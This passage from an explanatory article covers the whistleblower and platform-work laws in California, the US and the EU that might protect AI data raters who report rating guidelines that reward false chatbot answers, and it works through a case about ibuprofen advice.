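Even employees may lack protection when they complain about a chatbot's false answers, because the law covers working conditions and not the quality of the chatbot. Raters would have a better case if several of them complained together about a rating rule that affected them directly, such as one that took accuracy points away whenever they entered the correct answer.

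### Whistleblower rules in California

California's *SB 53*, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It forbids AI developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers. The law defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures someone.

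A vendor's rater will almost never qualify for the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. The law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which AGORA's copy and summary of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Vendors don't train such models. Most raters also aren't responsible for managing severe risks, and many aren't employees of anyone. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for leaving out contractors, consultants and outside auditors.

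The law also wouldn't cover most of what a rater might want to report. Apart from violations of SB 53 itself, it protects only reports of a "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime without human supervision or escape control, so bad advice about ibuprofen wouldn't count even if it harmed thousands of people.

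An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that this law doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. New York's law is broader on both points, so a freelancer there who reported a rule that endangered patients would have a stronger case. LawAI also thinks contractors who work full time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are employees.

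The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives contractors throughout the US one narrow protection. A company can't use trade secret law against someone for telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime or other violation, if they do so in confidence and only for that purpose. This applies even if a contract calls the guidelines a trade secret, as Claru AI's does. But the act doesn't stop a vendor from ending the rater's work.

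### The two European directives

The European Union (EU) Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which sets out what member states' national laws must achieve, covers far more people than the California laws. It includes the self-employed and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". That describes a vendor's rater well, and an NDA can't take the protection away.

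The directive is narrower about what people may report. They need reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data. Since August 2026, the list has also included breaches of the EU's AI Act. A rater who found strangers' addresses in a batch of conversations might therefore have better protection than one who found a rule that rewarded false medical advice. Before going public, a whistleblower must normally report to an authority and give it time to act, unless there is an imminent danger to the public.

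The Platform Work Directive makes it easier for people who find work through apps and websites, including those who do the work online, to claim employee status. If a platform controls how someone works, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans, notes that member states can largely decide what counts as control.

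Some of the directive's protections apply whether or not the worker is an employee. A platform may not process data about workers' private conversations or use their data to predict whether they will join a union. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately, so raters could discuss unclear rules without a manager watching. However, the directive doesn't clearly release them from their nondisclosure agreements.

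Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Many were behind schedule during the year. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). In August, Szabová (2026) called progress across the EU slow in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* and expected the main Czech rules to take effect on January 1, 2027, a month late.

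The delay matters because individuals generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it. An Outlier rater in a country without such a law can't yet use the directive to demand a written reason for a suspension, although data protection law may help. The directive also applies only to work done in the EU, so it wouldn't help a rater in Nairobi or the rater in Brighton whose story opens AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Outlier.

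### A guideline that rewards false answers

Suppose a freelancer in California is working under a contract like Claru AI's. The guidelines say "when both answers are on topic, choose the more detailed one". On the ibuprofen question, this rewards the long, wrong answer. The rater could take the problem to several people:

| Whom the rater tells | What the contract allows | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
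| The vendor, through the platform | Allowed | A correction or no reply, with little protection if the vendor stops offering work |
| Another rater | Probably forbidden | Removal if the vendor finds out |
| The lab | Forbidden | Immediate removal, and the lab could enforce the contract |
| A lawyer | Allowed in confidence | Advice on whether the rule breaks any law |
| A regulator | No exception | Protection from trade secret claims if the report is about suspected lawbreaking, but possibly the loss of work |
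| A journalist | Forbidden | Removal, lost pay or a court order |

The rule may not break any law. A lab is allowed to train its chatbot badly, and a preference for detail is an ordinary mistake. The rater would have more to report if the lab advertised the chatbot's medical answers as checked by doctors while paying people to choose wrong ones, because that could mislead consumers.

The rater's safest first step is to ask the vendor about one item, naming the rule and the error: "The detailed answer misses a drug interaction. Should accuracy come first?" The vendor might say yes. If it says no or doesn't reply, the rater can consult a lawyer, but few people would pay for legal advice over a task worth $5. Most would probably enter the long answer, skip the item or stop working on the project, none of which would look unusual to the lab.

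The lab could change this more easily than a legislature could, because much of the secrecy exists to protect the lab. It could require vendors to let raters anonymously send it the text of a rule and an item number. Users' conversations and unreleased models would stay secret, because the lab already has both. The lab would also have to assure vendors that it wouldn't hold an honest report against them, because a vendor that expects to lose the account over one complaint has a strong reason to find out who made it.
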